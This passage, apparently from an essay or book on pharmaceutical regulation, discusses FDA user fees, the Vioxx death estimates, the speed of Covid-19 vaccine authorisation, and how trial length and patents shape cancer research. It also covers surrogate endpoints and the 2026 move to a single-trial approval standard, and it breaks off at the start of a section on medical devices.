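Critics of the FDA reply that the government could certify drugs without banning uncertified ones. Klein (2008), in *Colleagues, Where is the Market Failure?*, asks what market failure justifies requiring permits at all. In a paper on the proper role of the FDA, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts argue that doctors, patients and insurers can together identify the best products. They also argue that the FDA should start from the evidence that the first doctors to use a drug would want to see.

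Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, proposed a system of "informed choice", in which the FDA would make sure patients knew a drug's risks but would not decide whether they could have it. One of Gieringer's examples was Oraflex, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved quickly and that left the market after poisoning 61 British and 11 American patients. Some other patients said it had helped them as nothing else did. Under informed choice, Oraflex would have carried a warning that it was new and might have unknown dangers, and each patient could have decided whether to take it.

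That would respect differences between patients, but it only works if someone has evidence to give them. Private certifiers have not been very dependable. The American Medical Association ran a "Seal of Acceptance" programme for drugs from 1929 until the mid-1950s. Katz cites the economist Peter Temin's explanation that the association dropped it because it needed money and could earn it from unrestricted advertising. Katz adds that a private certifier can't keep uncertified products off the market, and that buyers may get confused if several certifiers use different standards.

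Insurers have a better motive, because they lose money on drugs that don't work. In 1971 the Illinois public assistance programme warned doctors that it might stop paying for drugs that the Academy had judged ineffective, without waiting for the FDA to act. So an expert verdict could influence purchases without a ban, and faster than the official procedure could. But Illinois had not paid for the verdict it used, and an insurer that financed a large trial would be giving the result to all its competitors. If enough insurers together refused to pay for untested drugs, companies would have to run the trials, but for most patients the refusal would be close to a veto.

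Off-label prescribing, the use of an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved, is the closest existing example of the system the critics want. Doctors may prescribe this way where the profession generally accepts the use, so they and the insurers decide whether the drug works. Patients can benefit earlier as a result, as when American doctors prescribed propranolol for high blood pressure before the FDA approved that use.

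*Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size*, by Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite, examines drugs already on sale that the FDA later approves for an additional use. After the new approval, the share of patients with that condition who take the drug rises by 4.1 percentage points. Doctors could already prescribe the drug for that condition, so the increase cannot be explained by the lifting of a ban. Some of it may come from advertising, since companies may promote a drug only for approved uses, and some from insurers becoming more willing to pay. The result is still better evidence than anything from the 1960s that approval can enlarge the market for a drug.

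The evidence also supports the critics. Companies ran trials to win approval for new uses of drugs that doctors could already prescribe for those uses, which suggests that certification can be worth paying for even when the regulator can't block the use. However, all these drugs had already passed the FDA's full review for their first use. Doctors knew a good deal about their side effects and doses before trying them for anything else, and would know much less about a drug that had never needed approval.

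Dietary supplements are a harsher test, because American companies can sell them without proving that they work. Katz suggests that supplements may be a modern market for lemons. Sales alone can't refute this, because cheap products can survive on buyers who are uninformed or willing to gamble, even if good products that would need expensive research never reach the market. Private certifiers mostly verify what is in the bottle, not whether it works.

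But supplements also differ from drugs in that their makers usually have no patent, a point Katz cites from the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg. A company that paid to prove that a vitamin worked would also be helping its competitors. Eisenberg expects that requiring the same proof as for drugs would make supplements disappear rather than improve them. The lack of trials may therefore have as much to do with patents as with the lack of a veto. A company that pays to prove a new use for a drug whose patent has expired faces the same problem, since most of the extra sales may go to cheaper copies.

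## Faster decisions after 1992 and in the Covid-19 pandemic

A company must run trials to prove that its drug works, then wait while the FDA reviews the results. The 1962 amendments lengthened both stages, and most estimates of the resulting harm can't separate the two. In 1992 Congress tried to shorten only the review, through the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The Act let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewing their applications, without changing the standard of proof. In 2020 the developers of Covid-19 vaccines shortened the trial stage as well, though they still had to run large controlled trials.

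### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Companies pay one fee when they file an application and an annual fee for drugs they already sell. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753 and the annual fee is $416,857, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA puts its base revenue from these fees at about $1.5 billion. A drug with sales of $500 million a year brings in enough to cover the application fee in under four days, so a company gains from paying it even if approval comes only a few weeks sooner as a result.

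The industry has influence over the FDA's funding because the law authorizing its user fees expires every five years, and the agency then needs Congress to renew a large part of its budget. The current term ends in September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Critics also worry that an agency that depends on companies' fees will want to please them, but the fees don't reward individual approvals. The FDA sets its rates each year so that application fees supply 20 percent of a target total and annual fees the other 80 percent, according to a notice in the Federal Register, so one more approved drug spreads the same total over more products.

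In return for the money, the FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or within six for "priority" drugs, those expected to improve markedly on existing treatments. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The ten- and six-month goals still apply, but for new compounds they now run from the end of the 60-day check that an application is complete, so the planned wait is about twelve months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs.

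A missed deadline still doesn't put a drug on the market, and the FDA can meet one by turning a drug down.

Faster review can save only a limited amount of time because it doesn't shorten the trials. If trials take six years and review takes 33 months, a company waits almost nine years. Cutting the review to 19 months shortens that wait by about 13 percent.

### What the saved months were worth

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* how much sooner the fees had brought drugs to market, and used sales to estimate the value of the extra time. Suppose a drug's patent expires on a fixed date, the company makes $160 million a year from the drug until then, and patients value the drug at $100 million a year more than they pay. Approval one year earlier is worth $160 million to the company and $100 million to patients.

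They added up such gains under the first two versions of the act and arrived at $7 to $11 billion for companies and $7 to $20 billion for patients. To set an upper limit on the loss in safety, they attributed all the harm from the nine drugs withdrawn for safety reasons to the fees, even though the FDA might have approved some of them anyway. That harm came to at most about 56,000 lost years of life. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, valued the loss at $5.6 to $16.6 billion, against a gain of $18 to $31 billion.

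The weak point is the death count for Vioxx, one of the nine drugs. Merck sold Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to it, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. People report only a small share of side effects, and a heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis doesn't look like one. David Graham and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Lancet* in 2005 by comparing patients in a large Californian health plan who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. They estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the country. If 44 percent were fatal, as they assumed, between 39,000 and 62,000 people died.

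At Philipson and colleagues' own values for a year of life, those deaths cost between $32 billion and $232 billion, more than the fees' entire estimated gain. The upper limit that Philipson and colleagues put on the harm was therefore far too low. The corrected figure is still an upper limit, because it assumes that a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market altogether. If a slower review had only delayed the drug by one of the five years it was on sale, the fees would account for about a fifth of the harm, or $6 billion to $46 billion, which could be well below or well above the estimated gain. Whether the fees did more good than harm therefore depends on whether reviewers with more time would have spotted the danger in Vioxx, which cannot be determined from sales figures.

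### Approvals on the eve of a deadline

Some evidence suggests that reviewers miss safety problems when they hurry to meet deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that after 1992 the FDA's approvals bunched in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the withdrawal estimate runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

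As KFF Health News describes the result, drugs approved shortly before the deadline had more problems than those that got additional time and scrutiny. This suggests that the deadline itself contributed to the problems. Drugs that raise hard questions tend to use up the available time, which could also make approvals close to the deadline riskier, but then drugs that took even longer should have done at least as badly.

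FDA staff disputed the study's data and conclusion in a letter to the journal. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn revised their data and stood by the finding. In 2012, Carpenter and a different group of colleagues found the same pattern with a wider set of safety problems. They suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation, when reviewers consult outside advisers and decide on warnings.

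Research on review speed in general is more divided. The economist Mary Olson found in *The Risk We Bear* (2008) that drugs the FDA had reviewed faster later had more reports of serious adverse reactions. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no significant link the same year. Both studies relied on the same voluntary reports that missed most of the Vioxx deaths. A drug also gets more reports if more people take it or if its patients are sicker to begin with, and the FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs for serious illnesses.

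My reading would be unsafe to rest on any one of these studies, but they fit a fairly simple account.

By hiring more reviewers, the FDA can evaluate the same trials sooner with little loss of safety, but a fixed deadline can force a decision before reviewers have resolved their doubts. One mistake with a drug as widely used as Vioxx can cancel the gains from many faster approvals. Lowering the standard of proof could save years of trials rather than months of review, but the FDA would know less about every drug, however many reviewers it had. None of these studies measured the effects of a lower standard.

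Money for staff doesn't guarantee speed either. In 2012 Congress introduced similar fees for generic drugs. The median approval time then rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015, according to the economist Casey Mulligan. Approvals picked up only after 2017, when a new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and a new law gave priority to drugs with few competitors. Monthly approvals averaged 54 in the two years before Gottlieb arrived, 73 during his tenure and 61 in the two years after he left. Mulligan credits the change in priorities, though reviewers hired with the fees may also have needed a few years to work through a backlog of thousands of applications.

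### How the vaccines took eleven months

Developing a vaccine typically takes ten years or longer, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office. Moderna finalised the genetic sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December that year and Moderna's a week later.

Companies saved most of the time by doing steps at once that they normally do in turn. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), on the federal programme that supported the vaccines, describes companies combining or overlapping trial phases, running some animal studies alongside human trials, and relying on data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology. All the companies still collected safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting large trials.

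Companies also began mass production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They don't normally do this, because they would have to throw the doses away if a trial failed. The government took on much of the financial risk and had committed about $13 billion to the programme by the end of 2020.

The FDA released the vaccines under an emergency use authorisation, a temporary permission with a lower legal standard than full approval. The evidence has to show only that a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The agency asked for much more from a vaccine meant for millions of healthy people. Its requirements, set out for its advisers in *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (Fink, 2020), included at least one well-designed phase 3 trial. The vaccine had to prevent at least 50 percent of cases compared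 with a placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30 percent.

The second condition makes it less likely that a vaccine passes by chance. If 40 people fall ill in the vaccine group and 100 in a placebo group of equal size, the estimated efficacy is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 42 to 72 percent, so the vaccine passes. If the counts are 4 and 10, the estimate is still 60 percent, but the interval runs from below zero to 87 percent, so the vaccine fails.

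The FDA used these same efficacy criteria for full approval, but it allowed a shorter follow-up for emergency authorisation. Emergency authorisation required two months of observation after the last dose for half the participants, whereas full approval required at least six months of data on serious side effects. The FDA chose two months because serious immune reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks.

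Even that was contentious. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes reports that the White House had blocked the guidance before the FDA published it on 6 October. But some of the agency's advisers thought two months was too short, and one pointed out that the World Health Organization recommended three, according to RAPS's coverage of the meeting.

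Fink argued for requiring efficacy in an emergency because a weak vaccine could do more harm than good. People who felt protected might stop taking precautions, and wide use of a weak vaccine could make it harder to test a better one. The weak vaccine could also become the benchmark for later vaccines. If each new vaccine only has to be nearly as good as the last, efficacy can fall slightly each time.

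Both vaccines turned out to be about 95 percent effective. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November and received it three weeks later. The FDA's decision therefore took a small part of the eleven months, and trials took most of the rest.

### Pricing half a year's delay

Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* estimates the cost of a six-month delay to the Covid-19 vaccines at around a trillion dollars in the United States alone. The estimate treats infection as a cost of everyday activity. Let E be the amount of activity that exposes people to the virus, U(E) the value of that activity to them, and t the expected health cost of each unit of exposure. The benefit of a vaccine is then the change in U(E) − tE. A vaccine lowers t, so people go out more, which raises U(E) but also gives the virus more chances to spread.

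The simpler of Mulligan's two methods holds behaviour fixed and counts only deaths. At 500,000 deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of them saves 225,000 lives in six months. Mulligan values each life at $2.1 million, for a total of $0.47 trillion. The usual American value for a life, about $9.8 million after some adjustments, would give $2.2 trillion. Mulligan scaled the value per life down because people who died of Covid-19 lost an average of 4.1 years in good health, compared with 19.1 remaining for the general population.

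The other method allows for changes in behaviour. Mulligan (2021), in *Economic Activity and the Value of Medical Innovation during a Pandemic*, had estimated that shutting down all non-essential activity would cut private production by 25.4 percent and cost $4.3 trillion every six months, including lost schooling and unpaid work. If a vaccine restores 5 percent of production, it recovers about a fifth of that, or $0.85 trillion. Mulligan then adds the deaths avoided, which are fewer than in the first method because people are mixing more. Three of the nine combinations in the paper show the range:

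| Production restored | Deaths avoided | Value of renewed activity | Value of lives saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33% | $0.51 trillion | $0.17 trillion | $0.68 trillion |
| 5% | 50% | $0.85 trillion | $0.26 trillion | $1.11 trillion |
| 10% | 67% | $1.70 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $2.05 trillion |

In the middle row, renewed activity accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. Mulligan chose the 3, 5 and 10 percent as plausible values rather than measuring them. They depend on how long people would have kept restricting their lives without a vaccine. The Progressive Policy Institute (2024) notes that early valuations of a vaccine assumed restrictions would be extensive and lasting without one. One valuation, by the RAND Corporation, put the worldwide cost of having no vaccine at $3.4 trillion a year. Mulligan's middle figure for activity in the United States alone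 is half of RAND's world total for the same six months. If Americans had gone back to normal without a vaccine, much of the trillion dollars would disappear, though more of them would have died.

### Who was holding up the vaccine

The six months is also an assumption, which Mulligan invites readers to scale up or down, and not an estimate of how long the FDA held the vaccines up. At the middle rate of $1.11 trillion per half-year, each week of delay costs about $43 billion, so the three weeks that the FDA spent on Pfizer's application would have cost nearly $130 billion. That is a good reason to review applications quickly, but to save six months the FDA would have had to authorise the vaccines in June, before the large trials had produced any results.

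In June nobody knew that these vaccines would work so well. Mulligan's first method uses 90 percent effectiveness, which came from the trials that an earlier release would have skipped. If a candidate had a 50 percent chance of working that well and otherwise did nothing, its expected benefit would be half as large, before counting side effects or the harm from false confidence.

Supply was another limit. Companies were already manufacturing doses during the trials, whereas Mulligan assumes that a delay in approval pushes back every later stage, including manufacturing, by about the same amount. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March, and GAO found shortages of plant, materials and trained staff. If authorisation had come in June, there would have been very few doses to distribute. Likewise,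 a later authorisation would have let stocks build up, so vaccination could have made up some of the lost time.

Mulligan's most original point survives these objections. When a medicine is unapproved, people turn to substitutes, and Mulligan notes that many of these are outside the FDA's jurisdiction and need no proof of safety or efficacy. During the pandemic, the substitutes included closing schools and postponing medical care. One in five adults put off or skipped an appointment for a serious health problem. Halloran and colleagues, whom Mulligan cites, found that full in-person teaching avoided most of the drop in mathematics results seen with remote or part-time classes. Some districts would not reopen schools until teachers were vaccinated, so a later vaccine meant more months of remote lessons there.

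Mulligan finds the same problem in the opioid epidemic. In 2010, a harder-to-crush version of the painkiller OxyContin replaced the original, with the FDA's support. Several studies concluded that many users switched to heroin and then to illegal fentanyl, which killed far more people than the new pills saved.

A full account of a drug rule's effects therefore has to include what people do while they wait, which Peltzman left out because he compared drugs only with other drugs. But the FDA isn't responsible for everything they do. Most states closed their schools on 16 March 2020, the day Moderna gave its vaccine to a first volunteer, and no approval process could have had a tested vaccine ready by then. Other substitutes for a vaccine, such as working from home, were useful.

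Mulligan leaves the effect on the FDA's reputation to future research, but the agency took it seriously. In a summary of its advisers' discussions, the FDA (2020) reported that the speed of development was making people hesitant, and that problems with the Covid-19 vaccines could damage confidence in vaccines generally. Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the agency's vaccine officials, wrote in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence would depend on the rigour of the criteria, including the length of follow-up.

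If a vaccine works, a drop in uptake would have to be large or long-lasting to outweigh the benefit of releasing it six months earlier. Suppose 70 percent of people would accept a vaccine after full trials, but only 60 percent would accept one released half a year earlier, and the benefit each year is proportional to the number vaccinated. The later vaccine's total benefit would not catch up until three and a half years after the earlier release date. If the early vaccine turns out not to work, it brings no benefit to offset the lost trust, which also makes people less willing to accept the next vaccine.

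## How the proof required steers what companies research

The Covid-19 vaccine trials could finish within months because people were catching the virus every day. Proving that a treatment for early-stage cancer saves lives can take more than a decade, because most of the patients would live for years without it. If companies avoid drugs that take this long to test and develop others instead, patients lose treatments even though the number of new drugs may not change.

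*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives evidence that the proof regulators require steers cancer research. All eight lung cancer drugs the FDA had approved in the previous five years were for patients with the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, extended survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. The FDA had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer, and had approved only six to prevent cancer of any kind.

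### Trials that use up the patent

An American patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies almost always file before human trials begin, because a rival might file first or the trials might make the drug public and so unpatentable. Each year of trials therefore leaves the company one year less to sell the drug without competition.

Suppose a company patents two cancer drugs on the same day. Each needs three years of laboratory work and one year of FDA review. The drug for late-stage cancer needs four years of trials, and the drug for early-stage cancer needs 14. Better treatments will replace both 50 years after the patent filing.

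| | Late-stage drug | Early-stage drug |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on sale | Year 8 | Year 18 |
| Years on sale under patent | 12 | 2 |
| Years of use by patients | 42 | 32 |

Because of the longer trials, patients lose about a quarter of the years of use, while the company loses five-sixths of its sales under patent. If each drug costs $500 million to develop and earns $100 million a year under patent, the late-stage drug makes a profit of $700 million and the early-stage drug loses $300 million. The company will drop the early-stage drug even if it would do patients far more good.

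Two real prostate cancer trials, both published in 2011, differed in much the same way. A private company funded a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not.

Companies may also neglect slow projects because their managers care too little about distant profits. Budish and colleagues could not separate this impatience from the effect of patents. The difference matters for policy because longer patents would do little to motivate a company that ignores what it will earn 20 years from now.

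Dropping the efficacy requirement would restore the company's protected sales, but doctors would still need about 14 years to learn whether the early-stage drug saved lives, and the company would have less reason to find out.

### The contrast with blood cancers

Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. The number of trials falls steadily as patients' prospects improve:

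| Patients | Alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | Few | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | Not applicable | 523 |

They also divided patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Groups with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials, and the pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost to each cancer.

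The explanation could also be that early cancers are scientifically harder to treat, or that dying patients are willing to pay more. Leukaemias and lymphomas offer a way to check, because the FDA has long accepted blood cell counts and bone marrow measurements as evidence that a drug for these cancers works. These measurements are surrogate endpoints, which stand in for the outcome that matters, in this case survival. With a good surrogate, a trial can be short even if the patients live for many years.

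Among blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival improved. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had on average 112 percent more trials than other cancers. But among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the others. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials in that group too. This is fairly good evidence that trial length itself affects what companies research.

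The scarcity of trials for cancers with higher survival doesn't by itself show that companies choose badly, since anyone would prefer a quick project to a slow one, other things equal. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private funding. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Public money also paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years. All six cancer prevention drugs had relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. Public funders may have been filling gaps that companies left, so the difference between public and private trials only roughly measures how far companies' choices depart from what would be best for patients.

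To estimate the years of life at stake, they compared improvements in survival between 1973 and 2003. Survival improved more for blood cancers, especially those with longer survival times to begin with. If survival for other cancers had improved as much, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In these data, a patient who survives five years instead of dying sooner gains about 8.1 years of life, so the average gain would have been 0.132 × 8.1, or 1.07 years per patient. Across all Americans diagnosed in 2003, that comes to about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per year of life. The 95 percent confidence interval for that value runs from $7 billion to $172 billion.

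That calculation assumes that every other cancer could have had a surrogate as good as a blood count. Whether one exists depends on the biology of the disease, so the FDA cannot create one by relaxing a rule. The total also includes the benefit of getting any treatment sooner, which patients would gain even if patents and impatience had never distorted research. It is best read as a very rough estimate of the value of finding reliable surrogates, not of the harm from requiring proof of efficacy.

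### Giving companies back some of the time

Congress restores part of the patent time that companies lose during clinical trials. The 1984 law that made it easier to sell generic copies of newer drugs also extends a drug's patent by half a year for each year of trials. The extension cannot exceed five years or bring the protected period after approval above 14 years.

In the example, the extension raises the late-stage drug's protected sales from 12 years to 14. The early-stage drug would gain seven years, but the limit is five, so its protected sales rise from two years to seven. The late-stage drug then has twice as many protected years as the early-stage drug, down from six times as many.

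The FDA also enforces periods of exclusivity, during which it will not approve certain competing products. These run from approval, so long trials do not shorten them:

- five years for a new compound
- seven years for a drug for a rare disease
- three years for a new use of an existing drug
- six months for approvals involving children
- twelve years for certain biologic drugs, which are made using living cells, under a 2010 law.

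Exclusivity runs at the same time as any remaining patent, so the five-year period would add nothing for the early-stage drug in the example, which already has seven years of patent left. But if both drugs were biologics, the early-stage drug would have 12 years of protection and the other would have 14, and most of the bias against the early-stage drug would disappear.

Budish and colleagues favour extending this kind of protection to all drugs. In their model, the best policy goes further and gives the most protection after approval to the drugs that took longest to test. But patients would pay high prices for longer, including for drugs that companies would have developed anyway.

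The patent extension came 22 years after the 1962 amendments, so the early studies by Peltzman and by Grabowski and colleagues measured the effects of the burden of proof without this compensation. With the extension, a similar burden today should discourage research somewhat less.

### Approval before the outcome is known

Surrogates have been very useful for heart disease. The federally funded Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades, identified high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol as major risks. Later trials helped confirm that these were good surrogates, and the FDA accepted them. According to Budish and colleagues, almost all the leading heart drugs, including statins, reached the market because they lowered one or the other. A single company would have had little reason to pay for the Framingham study, because its competitors could have used the results too.

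Since 1992 the FDA has also granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on surrogates that are only reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must run a trial after approval to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails or never takes place.

Surrogates have saved a modest amount of time in cancer drug trials. Studies that measured how long patients lived before their cancer grew were about 11 months shorter than studies that measured survival, and studies that measured tumour shrinkage were about 19 months shorter. That time is valuable to a dying patient, but a good surrogate might save a decade or more in testing a preventive drug.

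A drug can improve a surrogate without helping patients. For example, it might lower a prostate cancer patient's level of PSA, a protein that tends to rise with the disease, without slowing the cancer. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Improving Methods to Collect and Analyze Overall Survival Data* describes cases the FDA has highlighted in which early results looked good but survival got worse. One was the BELLINI trial, which added the drug venetoclax to an existing treatment for multiple myeloma. Even in blood cancers such as multiple myeloma, a surrogate that works for one drug or disease can fail for another.

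Confirmatory trials are supposed to catch these failures, but the FDA has sometimes accepted weak evidence from them. Inside Precision Medicine's *Most cancer drugs granted accelerated approval do not improve survival* reports a study by Liu and colleagues of accelerated approvals that the FDA later converted to regular ones. None of the 28 conversions between 2013 and 2020 relied on response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink, but seven of the 19 between 2021 and 2023 did. In another case the FDA converted an approval even though the confirmatory trial found no improvement in survival or in the time before the cancer grew.

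A second result on tumour shrinkage adds little evidence about whether patients live longer. Companies also have little incentive to hurry a more demanding trial, because the drug is already on sale. The makers of old drugs were in the same position during the FDA's efficacy review.

Accepting a surrogate also encourages companies to develop drugs that improve it. If shrinking a tumour is enough for permanent approval, a company has less reason to look for a drug that also keeps patients alive. The blood-cancer result therefore supports accepting reliable surrogates. We can't use it to estimate the benefits of accelerated approval, which by design accepts surrogates that aren't fully established.

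### New uses for old drugs

Companies also neglect possible new uses of drugs that are already on sale. The FDA approved the diabetes drug metformin in 1995, and generic versions arrived in 2002. Cancer specialists then began to find hints that it might treat or prevent cancer, but no company would pay for a trial, and more than two decades later researchers still don't know whether it does.

*Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A company could probably patent the use of metformin against cancer, and the FDA could grant it three years of exclusivity for that use. But manufacturers of generic metformin could leave cancer off their labels and keep selling the same pills for diabetes. Doctors could prescribe those pills for cancer, and the company could not tell which prescriptions infringed its patent. Even if it could, it would mostly have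 to sue patients, and in some cases their doctors.

None of this is a problem before generics arrive, because one company sells every pill and earns money from every use. Research into new uses should therefore collapse when generics become possible. Budish and colleagues tested this on drugs that the FDA first approved between 1985 and 2014. Ten years before its protection was due to end, a drug had a 7 percent chance of gaining FDA approval for a new use that year. The chance fell every year after that and was close to zero once the protection ended.

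Two further findings suggest that companies had not simply run out of good ideas by then, or hurried to develop them all in time. Drugs with longer protection gained more new uses. And when a drug's protection ended, companies did more work on combination pills containing it, which get enforceable protection of their own. So they were still willing to invest in the old compounds when they could profit from them.

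The first finding is less conclusive than the second. A drug often has longer protection because its original trials were short, and its new uses may be quick to test as well. Drugs with longer protection could therefore gain more new uses even if the protection itself had no effect.

Budish and colleagues estimate that enforceable protection would have produced 0.1 to 0.4 more new uses per drug. With about 2,000 drugs approved since 1962, that makes 200 to 800 missing uses. They value each at $0.5 billion a year, for a total of $100 to $400 billion a year. The value per use is an assumption based on estimates for new drugs, so the total is only a rough indication of scale. Patients may already get some of the benefit through off-label prescribing.

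But unproven uses can also do harm. Doctors widely prescribed hormone therapy to prevent heart disease in women after menopause, until trials found that it raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. Running the missing trials is valuable partly because they might show that doctors should stop prescribing a drug for an unproven use.

The main cause of this gap is weak exclusivity, not the efficacy requirement. If the FDA approved metformin for cancer without a trial, companies would still have no reason to find out whether it worked. Regulation makes the problem worse by raising the cost of a trial that would earn little anyway. For example, the FDA's demands helped end Squibb's aspirin trial, but aspirin was also a cheap drug that many companies could sell.

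Regulation also helps companies protect new uses of their drugs. Before generics arrive, a company doesn't have to search for people infringing its patents on those uses, because the FDA keeps competing versions off the market while the protection lasts. The FDA can do this only because it has the power to refuse approval.

### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA usually asked for two convincing trials of a new drug. In 1997 Congress let it accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and many drugs have since reached the market that way. In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for vaccines and other biologic products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the normal standard (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*).

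The FDA followed in June with draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Under the draft, confirmatory evidence can include trials of the same drug for a related disease, trials of similar drugs, or data on how the disease develops without treatment. In the Federal Register notice, the FDA justifies the change by citing advances in biology and better data. The comment period ran until 22 September. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* later reported that the administration had withdrawn its nominee for commissioner, which adds to the uncertainty about the final version.

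A simple calculation shows what a second trial adds. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Suppose a drug that works has a 90 percent chance of passing each trial. The share of useless drugs among those that pass then depends on how many worked to begin with:

| Drugs that work, before any trial | Useless share after one trial | Useless share after two trials |
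|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

Confirmatory evidence that raises a drug's chance of working from 10 to 50 percent provides much of the assurance that a second trial would. If the evidence is weak, one in five approved drugs could be useless. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the draft follows this logic. The FDA may accept a weaker statistical result when there is already good reason to expect the drug to work, and may demand a stronger one when there is not.

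A second trial also protects against errors not caused by chance, such as an unusual group of patients or a poor choice of comparison treatment. To make up for losing that protection, the draft calls for a single trial with many sites, a representative group of patients and a comparison with current standard care.

Prasad and Makary predicted that the FDA's single-trial default would bring a "surge in drug development". The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills objects that they cited no evidence for this, and BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) says a surge is unlikely because the FDA was already approving drugs on one trial. A cancer drug developer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* has not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. AJMC, a managed-care journal, points out that the change should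 matter most for common diseases, because single trials were already used more often for cancer and rare diseases.

Other critics, former senior FDA officials, raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). BioSpace's *It’s Official* reported that the dispute had pushed out at least one high-ranking official.

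For very rare genetic diseases, the FDA has proposed a larger departure from the usual trials. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance from February on treatments tailored to individual patients, such as editing a faulty gene. Where there are too few patients for a randomised trial, a company could instead show that the treatment corrects the known cause of the disease and that patients do better than the disease's usual course would predict. This could make it worthwhile to develop treatments that the two-trial standard would have ruled out, but only for diseases whose cause scientists understand well.

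The one-trial standard may also encourage companies to develop drugs similar to existing ones. Evidence from approved drugs of the same type can count as confirmation, so a later drug could need less new evidence than the first of its type. That would make it cheaper to get approval for the minor variants that Kefauver complained about.

Requiring one trial instead of two does much less for drugs whose benefits take many years to appear. If a company would have run two 14-year trials side by side, dropping one saves money but no patent time. The draft also says that a clinical endpoint, such as survival, "is preferred when feasible" over a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage. That would reduce the risk of approving drugs that only shrink tumours, but if the FDA applied it strictly, preventive treatments and treatments for early-stage disease would take even longer to test.

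## What happened when approval rules for medical devices were loosened

The 1962 amendments changed the rules for every new drug at once, so there were no unaffected drugs to compare them with. Medical devices provide a better test, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for particular types of device at different times while leaving similar types alone. The economist Parker Rogers used these changes to measure how lighter regulation affected innovation and safety. Another economist, Ariel Stern, studied how much longer companies wait for approval when the FDA has no established way to judge their product.

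### Three classes of device

Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, after a series of well-publicised device failures. The agency sorts devices into several thousand narrow types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and assigns each type to one of three classes:

| Class | Examples | Usual requirement before sale | Average cost of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Tongue depressors | Register with the FDA | Not estimated |
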